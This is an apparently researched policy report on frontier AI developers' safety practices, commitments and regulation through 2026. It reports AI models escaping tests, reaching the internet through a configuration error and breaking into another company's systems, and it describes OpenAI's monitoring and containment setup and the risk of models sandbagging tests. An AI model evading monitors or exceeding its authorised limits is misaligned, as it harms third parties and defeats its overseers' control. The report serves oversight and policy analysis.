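Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a short model card, a summary of the model's abilities and test results, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a model card about six weeks later, around the time it replaced its draft framework. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model.

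Because the report was late, people used the model for weeks before anyone outside the company could check whether it had followed its own framework. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late or poor.

How a developer classifies a release can still determine how much it discloses. In its answers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies, Google DeepMind said it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests. The model card did not mention these changes. Google DeepMind considered the earlier Gemini 3 Pro its most recent new flagship under its framework, and it had published a fuller report on that model. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai said they had released the version they tested.

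### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The companies that made voluntary commitments at the White House in 2023 said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how far 16 companies had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models or had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of them scored every company on every question, using only what the company had published. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

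| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Apple | 13% |

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, averaging 17 percent, and eleven of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the standard for sharing information with the government.

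A zero means the researchers found no published evidence, so a company with good security that it kept secret would also score zero. This matters most for the security of model weights, because describing a defence in detail can help an attacker. Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they generated neither. Those marks could account for up to four of a company's 30 points.

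The scores also can't show a decline, since Wang and colleagues scored each company only once. They can't show what the promises achieved either, because some companies might have taken the same steps anyway.

The promise made in Seoul in 2024 to publish a framework is easier to check. Nine months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

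### What the 2026 scores add

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) summed up the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative. The headline was based on reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause.

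The companies' overall scores changed much less. The table compares them, on a scale from 0 to 4.3, with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 |

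Six of the seven companies' grades improved, while xAI's fell by almost half, and the average rose only from 1.40 to 1.47. Small differences mean little, because the institute changed some of its questions between the two editions and the grades depend on a small panel's judgement. OpenAI's grade had also been higher in the winter edition between these two. xAI's drop is harder to dismiss because it is so large. Reviewers found no evidence that the company had a meaningful safety team or any procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision.

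One part of the index grades companies only on the tests they have carried out, not on what they promise. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, the highest grade given.

The institute also asked companies how far they had put their frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind said all of its framework was in operation, while Anthropic and Meta said most of theirs was. OpenAI said it was still implementing its framework, more than two years after its first one. The institute could not verify these answers and assumed they were true.

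A company can answer accurately and still leave out a weak point. OpenAI told the institute that it monitored all standard internal use of its coding agents. A few weeks after the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test that the company was not monitoring.

Companies' openness about their models seems to have declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average score of 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to 37 in 2023. The 2025 edition included some new questions and companies, which may explain part of the drop. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but gain little from a high one.

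### Stronger safeguards and restricted releases

Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 that May. It added classifiers, programs that check conversations as they happen and block dangerous help with weapons, and limited how quickly data could leave the systems that hold the model's weights. Anthropic had narrowed its written security standard eight days earlier, but users still faced stricter safeguards than on any previous Anthropic model.

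Coulton (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though each new model could pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. The company trained models to respond safely to harmful requests and announced an advisory group of experienced security specialists.

Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, giving access only to a handful of trusted organisations in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The model could find and exploit unknown software flaws without human guidance, and it found thousands across almost all major operating systems and browsers. Limiting access meant giving up other sales, at least for a time, although a restricted release can still bring in revenue and publicity.

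In June Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards. The U.S. Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds, and the administration lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. During those weeks, the government was more cautious about the model than Anthropic was.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's first pause concerned Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 the company concluded that it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking ability. It then paused any work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

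OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported on 19 August that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold and that the new standards had caused significant costs and delays. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

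A shorter but broader halt followed in September. On the 20th, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. OpenAI was still holding it back on 18 November.

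The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. A delay of that length matters when rivals release new flagship models every few months, but OpenAI remained competitive and still began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. Shelving a finished model probably hurt the company more, because it had already paid for the training and could not yet sell the model.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's new monitoring system works in stages. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at each token (roughly a word or part of a word) it produces. If they detect a possible problem, other AI systems check the model's reasoning and actions for problems such as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. The most serious alerts go to staff, who are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

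The company estimates that monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored models. This is one of the few published estimates of the resources a safety measure requires, and it gives a rough idea of how much a developer could save by dropping one.

OpenAI replayed the records of the July breach to see whether the new system would have caught it. Business Today reported in October that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into the other company's systems. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, on an incident it already understood.

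The September escape was a better test because nobody had planned it. The monitoring system worked, flagging the escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the containment failed, even though OpenAI had strengthened it in response to the July breach two months earlier.

By November the company was training its frontier models without live internet access, inside several layers of isolation, and had teams of its strongest models try to break out. OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Staff could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, but it can take half an hour or more after the first alert for someone to decide to act.

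OpenAI seems to have adopted some of these measures before it had fully worked them out. On 29 September it called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing a framework for them, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Seven weeks later it listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. It may have progressed quickly, or been describing early versions that fall well short of the safety cases used in aviation or nuclear power.

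### What prompted the stronger measures

| Date | Measure | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | Tests could not rule out dangerous help with weapons |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to Claude Mythos Preview | The model proved able to find and exploit unknown software flaws |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some Astra work and reinforcement learning | Agents had broken into an outside company; tests suggested critical hacking ability |
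| September 2026 | OpenAI halts its most advanced training for 11 days | A model in training had reached the internet |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably kept to its limits in tests |
| November 2026 | Anthropic pauses general releases | Its safety and security measures needed time to catch up |

The 2025 safeguards and the restrictions on Mythos Preview are the best evidence that safety practice has not weakened. Anthropic adopted them because of its test results, which is how if-then commitments are supposed to work. It did so before the July breach and while its rivals were releasing models every few months.

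The August pauses are harder to interpret because the breach and the Astra results came within weeks of each other. OpenAI said it was not responding solely to the breach, in which Astra had played no part. But Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reported that the incident had made the company realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said staff could not proceed with their work until the new requirements were met, for "as long as it takes to get there".

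The order of events suggests that the breach influenced OpenAI more than its own test results did. The company had been planning for high-risk hacking ability since December 2025, yet in July it still wasn't monitoring the model that escaped. Monitoring became compulsory for its most capable training runs only after a model had harmed another company, although its tests had already indicated the risk.

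If so, the pauses are mainly a response to harm, which limits what they can show about competition but doesn't make them less valuable. After a public break-in, a developer that carries on as before risks lawsuits, lost customers and government action, so slowing down may make commercial sense. Slowing down also puts a developer at less of a disadvantage when rivals are doing the same, and Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic had found similar breaches by its own models. A better test of the erosion hypothesis would be whether a developer keeps a costly safeguard through a long period without accidents while its rivals do without it.

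### How much the evidence can support

Almost everything known about safety practice comes from the companies. They choose which tests to publish, and they supplied both the descriptions of the pauses and the answers to the Future of Life Institute's survey. They have much more reason to announce a stronger safeguard than a shorter test. One exception is the cut in testing time, which might never have become public if people had not spoken to the Financial Times. Similar cuts elsewhere could have gone unnoticed.

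The evidence is strong enough to show a change of direction only at OpenAI. Its testing was probably more hurried in early 2025 than in 2023, and its containment and monitoring are almost certainly stronger now than before July 2026. Competition was intense throughout, so it can't be the only influence on practice. Anthropic's safeguards have become stricter since 2025, but its models have also become more dangerous, and safeguards that were adequate for Opus 4 may not be enough for Mythos. The evidence on Google DeepMind and Meta is too thin to show a trend. The limited evidence on xAI suggests that its practice has deteriorated.

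OpenAI made many of its improvements without publishing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, which also makes them less secure. Until it publishes one, it could shorten a safety review or narrow its monitoring without revising that document, and outsiders might learn of the change only from another incident or leak.

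## Do binding rules stop the weakening once they apply?

Binding rules have not stopped developers from loosening their safety frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them replace those frameworks with looser ones. Six of the developers in Zhu's study revised their frameworks between January and July 2026, and four of them weakened more existing commitments than they strengthened. There have been too few revisions to tell whether the new laws slowed the loosening. California has sued one developer over its safety practices, apparently under older laws.

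### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The strictest duties apply to large developers, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, have revenue above $500 million a year. The table follows the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Duty | Who must comply | Deadline |
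|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish any material modification and a justification | Large developers | 30 days |
| Publish a report on each new model | All; large developers add the results of their risk assessments | No later than release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
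| Report critical safety incidents | All | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | All | At all times |

A large developer that breaks its own framework, misses a required publication or report, or misleads the public about its compliance can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. For a company this size, $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue. In the earlier hypothetical example, where a firm gained $2 million a month by dropping a safeguard, the maximum fine for one violation would offset about two weeks of that gain.

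The duty to report on new models does address one of the lapses of 2025, the late model cards from Google and xAI. A developer that now published a model card weeks after releasing a model above the computing threshold would probably break the law. It might still argue that an experimental release is exempt, because SB 53 doesn't count giving outsiders access to a model as a release if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

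The duty to report incidents is narrow, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The breach would therefore probably count only if a model had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI reported it, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state will publish anonymous totals from January 2027.

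The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents, and only what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not cover talking to journalists, which is how the public learned that OpenAI had cut its testing time.

### How a developer can lower its own standard

Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model. If it skips the test, it breaks the law, unless it has first changed "will" to "may" in the framework. It has to publish and justify that change, but no official has to approve it or find the justification convincing.

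It may also be unclear when a developer has to publish a change. DLA Piper (2025) notes that SB 53 does not define "material modification", so developers will be the first to judge what counts as one.

The law does prevent a developer from dropping a subject altogether, because the developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. But the law doesn't require thresholds to be low or safeguards to be strong.

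A legal minimum can even lead a company to weaken a voluntary commitment. Microsoft doubled the interval between discussions of its framework to twelve months "to align with regulatory obligations", according to its changelog, which Zhu quotes. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice both require only an annual review. The change is small, but it is unusually clear evidence of a rule's influence because the company itself gave the reason.

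xAI's record suggests that a law can also push the other way, at least for a while. The company revised its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 applied. It strengthened three commitments, added five and weakened one. In its next revision, six months later, it weakened 24, strengthened ten and added ten.

### What the European rules add

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months. According to Zhu, they must also attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and give the update to the AI Office within five business days.

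The AI Office therefore learns of a change sooner than the public does under SB 53. The public may not see the changelog at all, since signatories don't have to publish their full frameworks. The AI Office can compare each signatory's old and new texts, which is harder for outsiders when a developer withdraws the old one.

The bigger difference is that the AI Act itself requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Deleting a safeguard from a framework doesn't remove that duty. The Commission can decide that the remaining measures are inadequate, while California's attorney general mainly has to show that a developer broke its own framework or misled people about it. The Act's fines are also larger, at up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

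A developer that hasn't signed the code has the same duties under the Act but must show that it meets them by other adequate means. Meta, which refused to sign, isn't bound by the code's five-day deadline or its changelog requirement. It may have to explain more to the Commission, because it can't point to a method the Commission has already accepted. xAI signed the safety chapter, so the update duties apply to it.

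Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to request information from these developers, test their models itself and, in serious cases, restrict a model or remove it from the EU market. Requests for information can remain confidential, so public announcements from the first four months are a poor guide to how actively the Commission is using these powers.

### Revisions before and after January 2026

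Zhu compared revisions published before and after 1 January 2026, the day SB 53 took effect. The first comparison in the table covers only revisions that the developer explained in some way, while the second covers all twelve.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions with an explanation | 3 | 5 |
| Material changes a reader could not fully identify from it | 60% (92 of 153) | 67% (160 of 239) |
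| All revisions traced | 6 | 6 |
| Changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% (113 of 144) | 72% (117 of 162) |

On these figures, developers became slightly less open about their changes and slightly less likely to weaken commitments. Neither difference is good evidence about the law. Dividing the eight explained revisions at random into a first group of three and a second group of five would produce a rise at least this large about one time in five. Chance variation could also hide a real improvement of several points.

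The fall in weakenings depends on which companies are in each group. OpenAI is only in the first group, while Meta, Microsoft and Naver are only in the second. Only three companies are in both.

| Developer | Weakening share before | Weakening share after |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 74% | 38% |
| xAI | 59% | 71% |
| All three together | 74% | 78% |

Among companies that can be compared before and after SB 53 applied, the share of weakenings rose slightly. This doesn't show that the law made matters worse, because DeepMind's share fell sharply and each company has only one traced revision after the law applied.

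The date is also an imperfect dividing line. Anthropic had been discussing its February 2026 rewrite since early 2025, so much of the thinking came before SB 53 included a framework duty. DeepMind's September 2025 revision falls in the earlier group even though Google had already signed the European code. SB 53 may not apply to Naver, which is based in South Korea. A better test would follow several revisions by the same companies over the next few years, preferably including some companies that the laws don't cover.

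### Anthropic's second framework

Anthropic published the first version of its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 applied. It keeps this document separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. In one section of the framework, the company promises a changelog, with justifications, within 30 days of any material update. Zhu notes that the section's wording follows the Californian statute almost exactly, though the statute doesn't require a changelog.

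The arrangement, like OpenAI's pair of documents, raises the suspicion that a company might make modest promises to the regulator and more impressive ones that nobody can enforce. It could then weaken the unenforceable promises whenever it liked.

The revision dates don't fully support that suspicion, because Anthropic has tended to change the two documents together:

| Change | Main policy | Compliance framework | Days between |
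|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the AI research threshold clarified | 2 April 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 67 |
| Chemical and biological weapons threshold revised | 26 May 2026 | 8 June 2026 | 13 |
| AI research threshold revised again | 8 July 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 16 |

On each of these points, Anthropic first rewrote its voluntary policy and then changed the compliance document to match. The law did not stop it from changing these thresholds. If Anthropic keeps working in this order, a looser threshold in the voluntary policy could become the enforceable one within weeks.

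Some promises may gain legal force when they move into a compliance framework. Anthropic's detailed audit plan was voluntary when the company made it. A general description of security testing in the compliance framework has since replaced that plan, and the attorney general can probably enforce it.

SB 53 still covers a voluntary policy that a developer keeps in a separate document, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. The law makes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could change its mind about a voluntary goal without breaking this rule, but it couldn't safely claim to be running tests it had stopped.

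There may be an innocent reason for having two documents. Regulators need a stable description of what a company does, while a broader policy can include research goals the company might not reach. A company that could be fined for missing any of its goals would probably set fewer of them. The separation would be more worrying if the commitments in the compliance document stayed modest while the company kept removing commitments from the voluntary one, but there are too few versions so far to show such a pattern.

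### The first complaint under SB 53

The first prominent allegation of a breach came in February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had treated as a high cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the Midas Project argued that this risk level required safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place before release.

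OpenAI rejected this reading of its Preparedness Framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had explained in the model's safety report that the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model had both high cybersecurity risk and long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without supervision.

The Midas Project's reading was natural. An earlier commentary on the 2025 framework also said that high hacking ability alone would trigger these safeguards. But OpenAI wrote the sentence and may well have meant something narrower. A court would have to decide whether a developer can settle the meaning of its framework in a report it publishes with the model.

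The dispute shows that SB 53 is hard to enforce when a developer's framework is vague, because a regulator will struggle to prove that the developer broke it. The law therefore gives companies a reason to avoid precise promises. The good-faith exception wouldn't necessarily protect OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements, not failures to follow the framework. The attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action since the complaint.

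OpenAI published its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* three and a half months after the allegation. It may have done so to avoid another argument about the Preparedness Framework, but the European enforcement date in August was an equally good reason.

xAI may also have breached SB 53. Zhu found no published explanation for the company's revision of 30 June 2026, which replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general test of acceptable risk. If xAI counts as a large developer and the revision was material, SB 53 required it to publish a justification by 30 July. xAI could dispute either condition, or Zhu might have missed a published justification.

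### California sues under older laws

The authorities responded much more strongly to the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote in *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law. They listed earlier warning signs, such as tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

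California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. His department was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November, 319 days after SB 53 took effect.

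CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. News coverage doesn't mention SB 53 as a ground for the suit. Bonta called the breach the predictable result of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents.

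OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. The state has yet to prove its allegations in court. Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

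The older laws give the state some advantages over SB 53. Rebecca Boone's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 provides only a fine for breaching a safety framework. Under the older laws, the state also doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke a particular sentence of its framework.

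The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53. The total would depend on how a court counts violations, and a misleading statement that reached many users might count many times.

The suit also suggests that voluntary promises may have legal force before an AI law applies. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's assurances about safety were deceptive, a claim that doesn't depend on SB 53. If the court agrees, a developer could face penalties for misleading safety promises even in a state with no frontier AI law. That would give companies more reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them.

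## What could shorten the gap, or hold safety measures in place during it?

Legislators can shorten the gap by writing laws that an agency can update. Until a law takes effect, they can make it harder for developers to drop a safeguard, or at least to drop one unnoticed. Few such measures bind frontier developers so far. The most notable steps by the start of December 2026 were voluntary ones by Anthropic, which had let outside evaluators into its offices and delayed its next large training run.

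### The case for waiting

A law written early may regulate the wrong thing. Leicht wrote in July 2025 that he couldn't say whether a comprehensive AI law should cover models, finished products or whole companies, because the answer depends on how developers will build AI in a few years. The legal publication Lawfare has also warned that definitions in American bills may not fit later models.

Leicht looked for signs that legislators could use to act in time, but found none he trusted. Investment in computing power is not very informative, since the same chips suit almost any method. The effects of AI on jobs and growth are easier to see, but a sudden advance could do damage before they show up in the statistics. This is also a problem for people who want to wait for evidence, because it may come too late.

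The 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act mistakenly left out general-purpose models, but it would still have covered some uses of them if the EU had adopted it unchanged. Its rules on hiring software would have applied to a hiring tool built on a general-purpose model, though not to the company that made the model. The EU could have added duties for model makers later. Amending the Act in 2026 took about 250 days, although new duties would probably have caused more argument than the new dates in that amendment did.

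Compute thresholds have a different weakness, because they count only the computing used in training. California's SB 1047 used a threshold of 10^26 training operations in February 2024, and according to Broadband Breakfast the federal FRONTIER Act of July 2026 uses the same number. Suppose a developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's, and then lets it compute a hundred times longer on each question. The model may become far more capable, but it will still be above the EU's threshold and below California's.

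A fixed compute threshold can also cover too many companies. As chips get cheaper, smaller developers will be able to afford 10^26 operations. SB 53 limits this problem by reserving its main duties for developers with high revenue.

Requirements to publish plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers don't depend on how a model works, so they should last longer than rules that do. Leicht supports them, partly because they would show legislators what kind of AI is coming. But he doubts they are enough, and thinks politicians who warn of catastrophe and then propose only small measures will struggle to find allies. SB 53 fits both his support and his doubts, because its requirement to have a framework still made sense after Anthropic rewrote its policy but didn't stop the company from dropping the pause.

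The case for waiting to legislate is therefore fairly strong for detailed technical requirements but weak for disclosure rules. It also assumes that laws are hard to correct, which depends on how legislators write them.

### Laws that an agency can update

A legislature can fix a duty and let an agency decide which models it covers. The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold and can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the bill's threshold from 2027. This approach works only if the agency has expert staff and uses the power. Companies can also lobby the agency, with fewer people watching than in a legislature.

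A law can instead apply when a model reaches a measured level of ability, as the companies' own if-then commitments do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation that would, among other things, let a regulator block the training or release of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. A qualified agency would choose the thresholds, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that the essay doesn't suggest what they should be.

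Leicht had already argued that such laws are elegant in theory but work badly in practice. If the trigger is vague, an expert panel has to decide when it applies, and companies can't plan. If the trigger is a specific test, a developer can train its model to score low to escape the law. He also thought politicians would get little credit for passing a law that did nothing at first.

The political objection is now somewhat weaker. Anthropic stated in November that it had met its threshold for AI research, so a law with a similar trigger might apply immediately. The measurement problem remains, since Anthropic clarified or revised that threshold twice between April and July 2026. If a statute had contained the original wording, a court would have had to choose between its two meanings, and legislators would have had to vote again to change it.

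Regular review is a weaker way to keep a law current, because a recommendation changes nothing until someone acts on it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend each year, starting in 2027, whether to update the law's main definitions. The AI Act, as adopted, requires the Commission to review its list of high-risk uses every year.

Legislators can force themselves to act by giving a law an expiry date, but they may keep postponing the date instead. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyberattacks, was due to expire after ten years. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that Congress has extended it only for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. If a safety law were extended this way, developers would have a reason to wait and see whether it survived.

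### Emergency powers

An emergency power lets officials respond to a danger that legislators didn't foresee. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that disobeyed an order to suspend a dangerous model could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

Senate negotiators discussed another version in September, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reposted by Ya Libnan. Under it, the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors. A company could go to federal court to challenge an order blocking a release.

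Governments can already act quickly in some cases. The Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release in June 2026, without any frontier AI law. But officials can't suspend a model they don't know about, and METR found three at Anthropic that had finished training without being released.

How the power is used also depends on who holds it. President Trump has called the idea of an AI takeover a "hoax", so his administration might not use the power against a dangerous model. Another administration might use it against a company it disliked. Court review reduces the risk of such abuse but can't force a reluctant official to use the power.

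### Recognised outside auditors

Auditors can change their tests as models change, so a law that requires an audit needs less technical detail. Two Californian bills from 2025 addressed auditing, but neither became law that year. Senate Bill 813, in its early form, would have let the attorney general recognise private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits. Assembly Bill 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and stay financially independent of the companies they audited.

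The FRONTIER Act would require the very largest developers to hire a federally licensed body to assess their frameworks continuously. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, published in the opinion newsletter amuse, warns of a shortage of such bodies and gives a hypothetical example of three qualified firms with a nine-month wait. Anthropic's flagship models have come out about three months apart, so a wait that long could hold up three of them. Continuous assessment reduces this risk because it should take less time than approving every model separately.

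Representative Josh Gottheimer prefers a mandatory government review and has said that private audits alone aren't enough. David Sacks, a critic of AI regulation who has advised Trump on technology, opposes having any agency grant approval. Fortune (2026) quotes his complaint that "a DMV for AI" (the DMV issues driving licences in the US) would create long queues and handicap the United States against China.

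If a developer pays its private auditor and can choose among several, it may choose the least demanding. Licensing auditors helps only if the authority is willing to withdraw a lax auditor's licence.

### Keeping promises in place

The most direct way to keep a safeguard in place is to forbid a developer from lowering a published commitment without a regulator's approval. Other industries have similar rules. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, a regulator can't renew a factory's discharge permit on looser terms unless an exception applies, such as when new information shows that the old limit was wrong.

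AI developers would need similar exceptions. Anthropic's first policy required a safety margin that the company later found it couldn't measure, and a bar without exceptions would have kept that requirement in force. The bigger drawback is that companies would promise less. The bar would therefore work best with a legal minimum for every framework.

Zhu proposes a milder measure, a duty to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Zhu argues that a redline would meet this duty automatically because it shows every edit. But in the one redlined revision Zhu traced, the redline did not make clear whether two of the five material changes strengthened or weakened the commitments. A developer could also hide an important change among hundreds of trivial ones, so a list that labels each material change as stronger or weaker would be more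 useful than a redline alone.

The duty would take little work to meet, since a developer presumably knows what it has changed. It would also help auditors, because an auditor who sees only the current text would check the developer against a weakened commitment without knowing it had changed. But a developer could comply with the duty and still weaken every commitment on the list.

Requiring developers to announce a weakened safety measure thirty days before it takes effect would give critics time to object. Anthropic narrowed its security standard on 14 May 2025 and released Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Under such a rule, a change announced on 14 May would not have taken effect until 13 June. Anthropic would have had to announce the change by 22 April, meet the old standard at release, or delay the model. None of those options would have been very expensive.

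Liability can also discourage companies from weakening safety measures, and it doesn't have to wait for a new law. If a developer drops a precaution it once called necessary and someone gets hurt, the victim's lawyers can show the old policy to the court. In a passage Zvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, but that lawsuits alone can't ensure safety. Zvi agrees with both points. The early version of SB 813, by contrast, offered legal protection in return for certification.

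Leicht doubts that liability will work as well for AI agents that act with little supervision, because courts will find it harder to decide who was responsible. Liability also compensates people after the harm, which is of little use in the worst cases.

### Evaluators inside the company

All these measures depend on someone knowing what a developer actually does. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, examine how it trains models, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

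Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model isn't enough. A model can do harm while still inside the company, long before release, as an OpenAI model did when it broke into Hugging Face in July. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of the model. Apollo is trying to become an embedded evaluator, so it would gain from the practice, but the breach supports its argument.

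In October, Anthropic began giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and access to internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

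METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. If METR thinks the company has removed too much, it can say so publicly, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This protection is important because a company that controlled publication could hide the most important findings.

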